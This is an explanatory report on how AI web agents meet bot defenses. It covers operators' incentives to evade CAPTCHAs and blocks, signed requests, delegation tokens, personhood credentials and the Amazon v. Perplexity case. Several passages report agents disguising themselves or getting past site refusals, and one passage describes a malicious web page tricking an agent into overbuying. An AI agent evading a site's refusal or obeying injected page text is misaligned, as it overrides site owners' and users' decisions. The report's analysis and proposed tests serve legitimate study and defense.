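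Operators may keep more users if their agents get past defenses. Someone who wants concert tickets may prefer an agent that continues past a CAPTCHA to one that stops, and a company whose agent stops may lose that customer to a competitor. But the incentive to evade also depends on the value of the permitted alternative. Suppose an operator earns $2 per completed order and its agent can get past 80% of blocks. Each attempt at evasion is then worth an average of $1.60 before any penalty. If a merchant's official interface completes 90% of orders, using it is worth $1.80 per attempt, and the operator has no reason to evade the block. If there is no such interface and users leave, the operator earns almost nothing by stopping, so evasion looks much more attractive.

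Sites can discourage evasion by offering identified agents better access. Amazon's cloud division sells a hosted browser that can sign an agent's requests. Its announcement, reposted in HKU SPACE's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*, presents fewer CAPTCHAs as the benefit. Shopify offers a similar incentive by giving signed agents higher rate limits. These offers do little for an operator if sites would refuse its agents even after identifying them, and Perplexity has declined to identify its shopping agent to Amazon.

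Penalties are weak when nobody notices the evasion. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its own records, and the two affected organizations it had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. Transluce reported the June activity on the Department of Education's site to the department in September. A large AI company has a lot to lose from a lawsuit or a public scandal, so a small *q* may be enough to deter it. An anonymous developer with no brand and few assets has less reason to worry, and people who want an agent that evades blocks can run open-source software themselves.

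Agents show some signs of restraint by default. Many declined hCaptcha's puzzles in Roundtable's test, and Wang and colleagues saw no active evasion. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) also published a message from a self-described AI agent that said it had read sign-up forms with questions meant to screen out bots and had chosen not to apply. This is only an anecdote, since a person could have written the message or told an agent to write it.

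### What evidence would settle it

Each argument makes a prediction that operators, websites or outside researchers could check.

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for finished tasks encourage evasion | Evasion becomes more common during training that grades only the answer | It stays equally rare whether or not graders reward stopping |
| Users and competition encourage evasion | Customers leave agents that stop at barriers for agents that continue | Customers stay and accept handovers or official interfaces |
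| Weak penalties encourage evasion | Operators change little after sites detect and report violations | Operators restrict their agents soon after such reports |
| Training prevents evasion | Agents stop at unfamiliar barriers, even late in long tasks | Agents stop only at barriers like those in training |
| Liability and reputation restrain operators | Companies with more to lose evade less, even where evasion would pay | Large and anonymous operators evade equally often |
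| Better access rewards honesty | Disguised traffic falls when sites admit signed agents | Operators sign some requests and disguise the rest |

The most direct test would be to give agents ordinary tasks on realistic sites that refuse them, and count how often they stop, ask the user or try to get in anyway. Researchers could vary the user's instructions to separate the model's own tendency from the user's wishes. They would also need many trials, because an agent that respected all 300 refusals in a test could still have a true evasion rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an operator whose agents met a million refusals a month would see about 10,000 attempts to get past them.

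## How can an agent prove who runs it and whom it serves?

An operator that wants to be open about its agents needs a way for sites to check its claims. Any program can call itself "ChatGPT", and an IP address often shows only which cloud provider the operator rents from. Web Bot Auth is a protocol for adding a cryptographic signature to requests, which a site can trace to the operator's domain. It does not identify the agent's user, so other proposals are meant to show whom an agent serves or what that person has allowed it to do.

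### A signed request, step by step

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version of Web Bot Auth, which relies on a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check one.

Suppose a hosted agent wants to open a ticket seller's page.

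1. The operator has already published its public key in a file at a standard location on its domain.
2. The agent's software combines the seller's domain, the location of the key file, the current time and an expiry time, and signs the result with the private key.
3. The agent sends its request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the location of the key file.
4. If the seller's server doesn't already have the key, it fetches the file from the operator's domain over an encrypted connection.
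5. The server checks the signature and the expiry time, and the seller's own rules determine whether the agent gets in.

The sample request in the draft has these parts.

| Part of the request | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The site's domain | Stops anyone from reusing the signature at another site |
| Created | 1700000000 | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
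| Expires | 1700011111 | End of the validity period, about three hours later |
| Key ID | A short code | Tells the site which public key to use |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Marks the signature as belonging to this protocol |
| Signature-Agent | The operator's domain | Tells the site where to find the key file |
| Signature | A string of characters | Lets the site check everything above |

If someone changes the destination or the expiry time, the signature no longer matches. But the sample signature does not cover the address of the page requested, so anyone who obtained a copy could use it to request other pages on the same site until it expired. An operator can reduce this risk by signing that address as well. Meunier and Major recommend a validity period of no more than 24 hours.

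A stolen private key is a bigger problem, because the thief can sign new requests. The protocol has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove it from the key file, but sites keep copies of that file to avoid fetching it for every request. In the draft's example, a site may keep its copy for a day, so it could go on accepting the thief's requests until that copy expires.

### Who signs and who checks

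Web Bot Auth is still a working group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The September 2026 text expires on March 5, 2027 unless a new version replaces it. One of the protocol's headers has already changed. Some agents still send the old form, and sites may choose to accept it.

Companies are already using Web Bot Auth before its final version. In August 2025, Lee named the first agents and browser services whose signatures Cloudflare would recognize: ChatGPT Agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. OpenAI's and Amazon's hosted browsers can also sign requests, and both Cloudflare and Shopify check signatures. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay also build on Web Bot Auth, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. They let merchants recognize shopping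 agents registered with a payment network.

Many agents still send unsigned requests, including four of the seven that Wang and colleagues tested. There appears to be no public figure for the share of agent traffic that carries a valid signature.

### What a signature leaves open

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at a particular web address signed the message. It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. When Browserbase announced its support for the protocol, it said it would be able to "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents cryptographically, but a signature cannot establish intentions.

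A site that sees a valid signature from OpenAI's domain can reasonably conclude that OpenAI runs the agent. A browser service's signature is less informative. Browserbase's, for example, identifies Browserbase but not the company that built the agent or the person using it.

An operator with a bad reputation can also start again under a new web address. The protocol does not try to prevent this, because its designers meant it for honest operators that want sites to recognize them on later visits. A signature becomes useful once a site, or a service working for it, has a record of how that operator's agents behave. Cloudflare keeps such records in a directory called BotBase. According to Lee and Elmore, it will withdraw verification from operators that abuse its trust, which gives established ones something to lose. (Who should control such lists is a separate question.)

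Signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major write that a site can infer nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, since the visitor may be a person, a bot or an agent whose operator never adopted the protocol. Sites can still treat unsigned traffic worse, as Shopify does when a visitor appears to be automated. If many sites do this, operators that want reliable access will have to sign, even though the standard leaves it optional.

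This system works poorly for local agents. A company can guard a private key on its own servers, but a key shipped in every copy of a program would soon leak. Each copy could have its own key, but Meunier and Major warn that sites could use a key tied to one person to track that person.

### Proving that a visitor is an AI agent

A signed request may also come from an ordinary script that uses no AI model. This is a problem for services built for agents, because a script can send thousands of junk submissions without paying for any tokens. Xu and Li propose Proof-of-Agentness, a way for a site to get evidence that a language model is taking part in an interaction. A model takes part if its output helps interpret information, choose an action or write a response.

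One version of the test uses the reading-comprehension questions whose token costs appear earlier. The site fills the blanks in a template passage with random names and values, then calculates the answer from those values. The visitor receives only the finished passage and a question about it. Because the site doesn't need a model to write or mark the test, it avoids the expense that made "reasoning gates" impractical for small sites. But it has to keep its templates secret and replace them from time to time, because anyone who collected enough questions could work out the patterns and write a script to answer them.

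The other version relies on how visitors behave. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to a shopping site by 12 people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks they had not trained on. The result is encouraging, but 12 people are too few to establish how often the method would misclassify humans.

The reading test does not show that a model controls the whole visit, because a script that consults a model only for this answer also meets the definition for that step. At the list prices in the earlier table, the cheapest model would answer for 0.04 to 0.25 cents, about what CAPTCHA farms charged per solution in 2023. The test therefore mainly adds a small cost to automation. It gives no evidence of who sent the agent, and people can answer the questions too.

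### Showing what the user has allowed

A ticket seller may care less whether a visitor is an agent than whether the cardholder agreed to the purchase. *Position*, a paper by South, Marro and colleagues (2025) for the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes authenticated delegation as a solution. It would let a site verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted a particular action.

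The proposal extends two widely used standards, OAuth and OpenID Connect. OAuth lets someone give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password, such as letting a scheduling app read their calendar. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to let a site confirm who someone is through an identity provider, such as the company behind a "Sign in with" button.

In the ticket example, the buyer logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there, or the AI company registers it automatically. The buyer then issues a delegation token, a signed record of what the agent may do. The token might allow the agent to buy two tickets to one concert before midnight for no more than $300. The agent presents the token at checkout, and the seller verifies it with the identity provider.

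The seller can enforce this limit, which it could not do with an ordinary instruction to the agent. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into ordering ten tickets, the seller can reject the order because the token covers only two. An agent that logs in with its user's password can usually do anything the user can do on that site. South and colleagues criticize OpenAI's early Operator agent for storing log-ins as browser cookies, which made it harder for users to revoke access or check afterwards what the agent had done.

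Permissions are harder to write for less precise requests, such as "good seats at a reasonable price", which a seller cannot enforce. South and colleagues suggest having software translate such instructions into exact rules. But a translation can be wrong, so the user may need to review it, which takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. South and colleagues also doubt that today's one-time approval screens will work well enough as agents connect to more services. A user who is asked for approval 40 times a day may soon start clicking "allow" without reading.

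The technical standards are also incomplete. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual proposal from July, lists seven gaps in them. One is that there is no common format for recording which agent used whose credentials, for what and when. Such a record could matter in a dispute over a purchase. The IETF expanded the remit of its OAuth group in June 2026 to cover agents acting for users, and several dozen individual proposals now address some part of the problem.

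Participants at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco discussed a more basic ambiguity in existing standards, which have not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). The difference matters when millions of people use the same agent, or when an agent starts a second agent to do part of its task. In the second case, the seller may need to know whether the buyer's permission extends to the second agent.

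### How much the site needs to know

Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, argues that a site can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. A ticket seller, for example, needs to know that the payment is valid and the order is within the buyer's limits, but it may not need the buyer's name. South and colleagues use a stricter definition, which ties the agent to a specific person.

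An agent can reveal more about its user than ordinary browsing does. In Flanagan's example, a site learns little from seeing someone compare flights, but the instructions to an agent might show that the person has a medical condition, has a limited budget and is flying to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. No single company needs all of this, yet a shared identifier could let several companies combine what each one learns. South and colleagues propose reducing the risk by giving an assistant separate credentials for separate parts of the user's life, such as work and home. This would keep a site from linking the two if the credentials had no identifier in common, though the company running the assistant might still see both.

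### Acting against one user of a shared agent

A site that has no information about the people behind an agent may restrict all of them because of what one did. In Cloudflare's example, an attack comes from an AI agent platform. The usual response, blocking the source, would also shut out users who only want to order a pizza.

On November 5, 2026, Cloudflare published *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, a set of proposals for this problem based on what it calls the Intermediation Principle. According to Rijo, the principle holds that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent stands between them. A site should be able to recognize a returning customer who sends an agent and hold that customer responsible for abuse. It should also be able to recognize the agent and its operator and hold them accountable, because agents can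 do things that no person could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at once.

The post also grades user identity on a four-level scale. It focuses on hosted agents, which hide the user's own device and connection from the site. Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to turn the proposals into standards but did not name its members, so it is hard to judge how much support the coalition has from other operators and sites.

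Some Cloudflare customers can already use Hashed User IDs, which are codes that Cloudflare calculates from the usernames people enter on a site. A username always produces the same code on one site, but a different code on other sites. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that a site's owner can use the codes to see which accounts are most active, notice log-ins from unusual countries, or block a single account. Cloudflare says it does not log or store the usernames.

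Suppose 10,000 customers use the same shopping agent and 20 of them abuse the site. If the site blocked the agent, it would also turn away the 9,980 honest customers, which it could avoid by blocking only the 20 abusers' Hashed User IDs.

The method works only for people who log in. A news site open to everyone has no username from which to calculate a code. A blocked user can also open another account. Lee argues that having to keep creating credible accounts adds "massive friction" for attackers, but this seems to depend heavily on the site. Verifying a fake account costs an average of 8 cents on Facebook and $1.02 on WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge. An 8-cent penalty is modest, although a site can strengthen it by limiting what new accounts may do.

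### Anonymous tokens

Anonymous tokens let a visitor show that they passed a check without revealing who they are. The issuer that performed the check signs the token without seeing it, using a technique called a blind signature. One version of the Privacy Pass standard works this way.

For example, the issuer could publish two numbers, *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, and keep a third, *d* = 7, secret. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer chooses the numbers so that raising a number to the power of 3 and then 7 gives back the original.

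1. The visitor's browser picks a token, 5, and a random number, 2. It disguises the token by calculating 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the issuer the 7.
2. The issuer checks the visitor, for example with a CAPTCHA, and signs by raising 7 to its secret power. The result, 7⁷, leaves a remainder of 28.
3. The browser divides 28 by its random number, 2, and gets 14. This is a valid signature on the original token.
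4. The browser gives a site the token 5 and the signature 14. The site calculates 14³, finds a remainder of 5, and accepts the token.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, while the site has seen only 5 and 14. Many other tokens could have produced the same 7 with a different random number, so the issuer cannot match the two transactions even if it later compares records with the site. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits so that nobody can work out the secret number. Sites must also record which tokens they have accepted, or a visitor could reuse one.

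A token hides a visitor only among the people who hold tokens from the same issuer. If an issuer has served ten people that day, a site that learns this knows the visitor is one of ten people.

sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post, explains why the company wants both tokens and signed requests. Search crawlers and other large systems can identify themselves publicly without much loss of privacy. People, and assistants acting for them, make fewer requests and have more reason to stay anonymous. The summary also reports a trade-off: a system can be decentralized, anonymous or accountable, but at most two of these at once. If anyone can issue anonymous tokens, for example, a person whom one issuer cuts off can simply go to another.

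*Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Cloudflare was working with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft on a related protocol, PACT. A site that already knows a user could vouch for them anonymously to other sites, sparing them repeated tests. People without an established account anywhere might benefit less.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential, as Steven Adler and colleagues described it in 2024, lets someone show a site that they are a real person without revealing which one. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, whereas one person can collect many anonymous tokens.

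The issuer first has to make sure that nobody enrolls twice. It might check passports or, like the company World, scan people's irises. The credential then produces a different pseudonym for each site. That pseudonym stays the same whenever the person returns, so the site can limit them to one account or ban them. Two sites that compare records see unrelated pseudonyms. Unlike with a Hashed User ID, choosing another username does not produce a new pseudonym.

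South and colleagues see a use for such proofs in online spaces reserved for people. A forum could admit agents sent by a verified person while keeping out bots acting for no one.

The proposals expose different information to different parties.

| Method | What the site learns | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Which domain's key signed it | The operator can see which sites fetch its key |
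| Delegation token | The agent, its user and its permissions | The identity provider may see where the agent uses the token |
| Hashed User ID | That the same account has returned | Cloudflare processes the username but says it does not store it |
| Anonymous token | That someone passed the issuer's check | The issuer knows who passed but not where they use the token |
| Personhood credential | That the same person has returned | The issuer knows who enrolled but not which sites they visit |
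| Proof-of-Agentness | That a model probably took part | Nobody else needs to learn anything |

Even an anonymous system can become intrusive if sites start requiring visitors to prove more. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes a warning that "what gets proven can expand" once the infrastructure for anonymous proofs exists. Visitors might then need an account with a particular company to read a page. Sites would shut out people who cannot or will not enroll with an accepted issuer, as CAPTCHAs already shut out people who cannot solve them.

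Proof of personhood is also weak evidence of how a visitor will behave. In an April post, Cloudflare (2026) pointed out that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". A scalper, for example, is a real person and can get a personhood credential.

### Would people rent out their identities?

CAPTCHA farms exist because people will sell a few seconds of effort for a fraction of a cent. If sites asked for proof of personhood instead, people might sell that proof. An abuser could then run bots under the sellers' identities, even though the sellers had no other part in the abuse.

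People have also sold or rented out earlier credentials. Sellers offered phone-verified Craigslist accounts, and some households rent out their internet connections through residential proxy networks. In May 2023, news outlets reported that people in China were paying, in some cases $30 or less, for personhood credentials called World IDs that others had obtained by having their irises scanned. These cases show that a market can form, but not how large it would become if many sites required such credentials.

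If a middleman kept two-thirds of the reported $30 price for a World ID, the person selling it would receive $10. A worker who solved reCAPTCHAs for 2Captcha in 2021 could earn about 18 cents an hour, so earning $10 would have taken about 56 hours. Many CAPTCHA solvers would probably accept that offer.

Adler and colleagues anticipated that people would transfer credentials. They argue mainly that limiting each person to one credential limits the damage from these transfers. An abuser who wanted 10,000 accounts on a single site would need credentials from 10,000 people, which would cost $300,000 at $30 each, compared with $800 to verify the same number of Facebook accounts at 8 cents each. The limit is a strong defense against abuse that depends on having huge numbers of accounts on one site, even if every credential is for sale.

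The protection is much weaker when an abuser needs only a few accounts on each of many sites. Because sites cannot link a person's pseudonyms, a broker could use the same credential on every site. A $30 credential used for one account on each of 500 sites would cost 6 cents per account, less than a Facebook verification. The privacy that protects honest holders from tracking also prevents one site from warning the others about a rented credential.

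Issuers can also make credentials harder to hand over. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials could expire or require regular re-authentication, so that a buyer would need the original holder's help again. World has added a check that compares the app user's face with a picture taken at enrollment. An issuer could let people reclaim a credential by enrolling again, which would lower its resale price because buyers could not rely on keeping it.

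These measures raise the cost of renting a credential, but they may not end the trade. If a site asks for face checks, a broker could pay the credential's holder to be on call for them. The work would resemble solving CAPTCHAs, except that neither software nor another worker could replace the holder. The holder might earn more as a result, but would also take on more risk, because a site that banned the pseudonym would ban the holder too, and nobody can get a second credential from the same issuer.

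Frequent checks would also interrupt honest users of agents. Someone who asks an agent to buy tickets overnight doesn't want to wake up for a face scan. But without the scan, the seller can't tell whether the agent works for the person who enrolled or for someone who has rented that person's credential, because in both cases the credential is valid and the agent has permission to use it.

A delegation token that names its user would give the seller someone to hold responsible, which might make people more reluctant to rent out their identities. But it would require every honest buyer to give up anonymity. It would also penalize the person who rented out the identity, who may be poor and live in another country, while the abuser's name would not be on the token.

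## May a website lawfully refuse an agent?

In the United States, a website may generally block an agent or ban it in its terms of service, even when the agent has its user's permission. Competition or disability law might limit that freedom in particular cases. The site's legal options are less clear if the agent enters anyway. In the leading case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to win under the main US anti-hacking law. The trial judge had accepted that Perplexity's agent had its users' permission, so better proof of delegation would not have settled the dispute.

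### How the dispute began

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon says the companies agreed in 2024 to pause such shopping and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in its requests, a step that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

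Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA, enacted in 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and lets victims sue.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The judge found that Amazon was likely to win, but considered the question close, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court vacated the injunction on August 4.

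### Who entered Amazon's computers?

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to do, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show that the access caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The judges decided only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, and their answer depended on how Perplexity's assistant works.

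1. The user asks the assistant to find a product, and the browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon.
2. Amazon's server sends the page to that browser.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers reply with an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. The assistant clicks the button, and the user's browser sends Amazon the next request.

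Perplexity's servers take part only in steps 3 and 4, where they exchange data with the user's computer, not with Amazon. The court took "access" to mean entering a computer system and concluded that the user had entered Amazon's system with the assistant's help. The assistant itself could not violate the CFAA because the law applies to people and organizations, and the court considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced." The claim under California law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

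Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a company that let people manage several social networks in one place. The Ninth Circuit held that once Facebook had told Power to stop, Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from Power's users. The judges in the Perplexity case pointed out that the earlier court had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. They also noted that Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

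The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, someone who had only asked its browser to find a cheaper stroller might be guilty of helping, which would be a harsh result.

The ruling is narrow. The court found that Amazon would probably lose on the evidence so far, but the case continues. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The judges also left open whether a company with more control over its agent could count as the one gaining access.

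That leaves hosted agents in a weaker position, because their operators' servers contact the website directly, and the court found no such contact in Perplexity's case. Even if a local agent and a hosted one followed the same user instruction and clicked the same buttons, only the hosted agent's operator might face a CFAA claim.

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) proposes a test based on whom the agent is acting for. An operator would normally share its user's right to enter, but would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes, such as copying Amazon's prices into its own database while buying the user a stroller. This test makes more sense than one based on the location of a server. However, a site usually can't see what the user asked for, so it would often have to sue to find out whether the operator had gone beyond the request. Wu answers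 that the site can check its own records of the agent's requests and obtain the rest during the lawsuit, but few small sites could afford to do that.

### The case for each side

Amazon's strongest argument is that only the store, not the customer, can give an agent permission to use its site. The company compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026), Amazon argued that the ruling weakened site owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents".

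*Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon also objects to the assistant sending private account information to Perplexity's servers. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and its other evidence of harm, such as the risk that the assistant might not choose the best price, weak and abstract. The security risk of browsing agents in general is more serious than that record suggests, given that Google itself has warned users about malicious instructions hidden in web pages. But a risk shared by most browsing agents doesn't prove that Comet had harmed Amazon.

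Perplexity argues that people should be free to choose their own tools. It compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number without anyone suggesting that Apple has entered the store. The comparison is imperfect because autofill only enters saved details, while Perplexity's servers determine what the assistant does next. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of blocking ways around its "pervasive advertising", and Amazon told reporters that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages.

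Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity mainly because a broad reading of the CFAA could harm others. EFF says large companies often use the law to bully people who make helpful tools, and that the law worries even developers whose software only lets people visit sites in new ways. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the ACLU, called the decision a win for independent journalism and research. Researchers who study social networks sometimes need software that collects what users see in their own accounts, and a platform could use the threat of prosecution to stop them.

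These arguments are persuasive against treating the assistant as a hacker, but less so against requiring it to identify itself, because a user's right to choose a tool does not obviously include a right to hide it from the store. Perplexity's difficulty is that Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it. If every store can block agents, users gain little from a right to use one, but Amazon can't exercise its right to refuse agents it can't recognize.

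### What has happened since August

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands.

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. This is so far only an allegation. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's, it could revive the CFAA claim, because the ruling assumed that they did not.

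Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' log-in details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

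### Suing under a contract

Amazon's most direct alternative to the CFAA is to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), quotes a footnote in which the court said its decision did not stop Amazon from doing this.

Contract claims have worked against scrapers. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the CFAA. The trial court later held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. But in 2024 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's contract claim against the data company Bright Data, because Meta's terms did not cover logged-out scraping. A shopping agent usually needs its user's account, so at least the user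 has agreed to the terms.

The operator may not have agreed to anything, which leaves the site with a choice of imperfect claims.

| Claim | Whom the site could sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The user, or an operator that accepted the terms | Most sites don't want to sue their customers |
| Interference with a contract | The operator | The site must show that the operator knowingly caused users to break the terms, and that this did harm |
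| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) | Whoever sends the requests | California requires harm to the computer system |
| Copyright infringement | Whoever copies protected material | Copyright does not cover prices and other facts |

A website has a stronger trespass claim against a crawler than against a shopping agent. In 2000 a judge ordered the auction search site Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay, which it had been accessing about 100,000 times a day. An agent that opens 30 pages to buy a stroller puts hardly any load on a server, and California's highest court ruled in 2003 that unwanted messages alone do not amount to trespass.

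A site can also punish the user without going to court. Wu notes that Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of people who use forbidden agents, and that nothing in the record suggests it has done so. Amazon would lose customers by closing accounts, whereas suing Perplexity costs it only legal fees. Goldman worries that such terms could put ordinary people in legal trouble for failing to check whether each site they visit allows their software. Goldman also doubts that the law should ignore a refusal as clear as Amazon's.

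### Is getting past a bot check illegal circumvention?

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 offers sites a potentially stronger claim. It forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools made mainly for that purpose. The ban on supplying tools matters for agents because it applies to the supplier even if only the user operates the tool.

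Two older cases show that evading anti-automation defenses can violate the DMCA. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a preliminary injunction against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy tickets in bulk. The judge found that getting past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA probably violated the DMCA. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned Glider, a program that ran on players' own computers and played the online game *World of Warcraft* for them. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used software called Warden to detect such programs. The Ninth Circuit ruled that Glider's maker had violated the DMCA by selling a program that evaded Warden. The players who used Glider had broken their contract but had not infringed copyright.

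Like a local agent, Glider acted for its user on the user's machine. The most important difference is that a browsing agent has many uses that involve no evasion, so its operator can argue that it is not mainly a circumvention tool. That defense would be weaker if the operator had added a feature specifically to get around a site's block.

The site must also show that its barrier controls access to a copyrighted work. Amazon's product photographs may qualify, but anyone with an ordinary browser can see them. In 2004 another appeals court rejected a DMCA claim by the printer company Lexmark, partly because buyers could read the supposedly protected program another way. A claim based on a check that blocks only certain software could fail for a similar reason.

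Recent cases against AI companies and scrapers have begun to test this. In December 2025, a New York judge dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented robots.txt, because the file is only a request that crawlers stay away. Bot checks, however, can block crawlers. That same month, Google sued the scraping company SerpApi, alleging that it had circumvented SearchGuard, which protects Google's search results. Reddit had made a similar claim in October 2025 against several defendants, including SerpApi and Perplexity. As of September 2026, ZwillGen still said only that DMCA claims "may be effective", and no appeals court appears to have decided whether a modern bot check on an openly readable website qualifies for protection under the DMCA.

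### The law on ticket bots

Congress wrote a more specific rule for tickets in the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of December 2016. The act forbids circumventing a technical measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of buying. It covers events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It also forbids reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the circumvention or should have known about it.

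Despite the law's name, its central ban does not depend on whether the buyer used a bot. An agent that buys two concert tickets within the posted limit does not break the law merely by being software. But if it jumps the online queue, it might break the law even if its user wants only two seats and does not plan to resell them. The law does not specify whether the user or the operator would be responsible, so a court could face the same question as in the Perplexity case.

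The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce the act but have rarely done so. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The brokers agreed to judgments totaling more than $31 million but had to pay only about $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, alleging that the Maryland broker had bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in little more than a year. For one Taylor Swift concert, the company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets, about 5.6 per account, when the limit was six per buyer. Spreading purchases this way can make a large broker look like a group of fans. A month later, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits. If that is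 true, better bot detection would not have solved the problem, because Ticketmaster would have had little reason to use it.

### How European rules compare

No European Union law gives agents a general right to access websites. Several rules affect what agents can do on them, and each covers a different activity.

| Rule | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Directive on attacks against information systems | National laws due by September 4, 2015 | Countries must criminalize serious cases of unauthorized access that breach a security measure |
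| Copyright directive, general data-mining exception | National laws due by June 7, 2021 | Anyone with lawful access may copy works for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out |
| Consumer law on ticket resale | May 28, 2022 | Traders may not resell tickets to consumers if they used software to get around purchase limits |
| AI Act, copyright policy | August 2, 2025 | Providers of general-purpose AI models must have a policy for respecting data-mining opt-outs |
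| AI Act, disclosure | August 2, 2026 | Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious |

The first directive treats access as unauthorized unless the owner or another rights holder of the system has allowed it. Whether an account holder's permission is enough for an agent depends on national law and the facts. The Ninth Circuit's ruling has no force in Europe.

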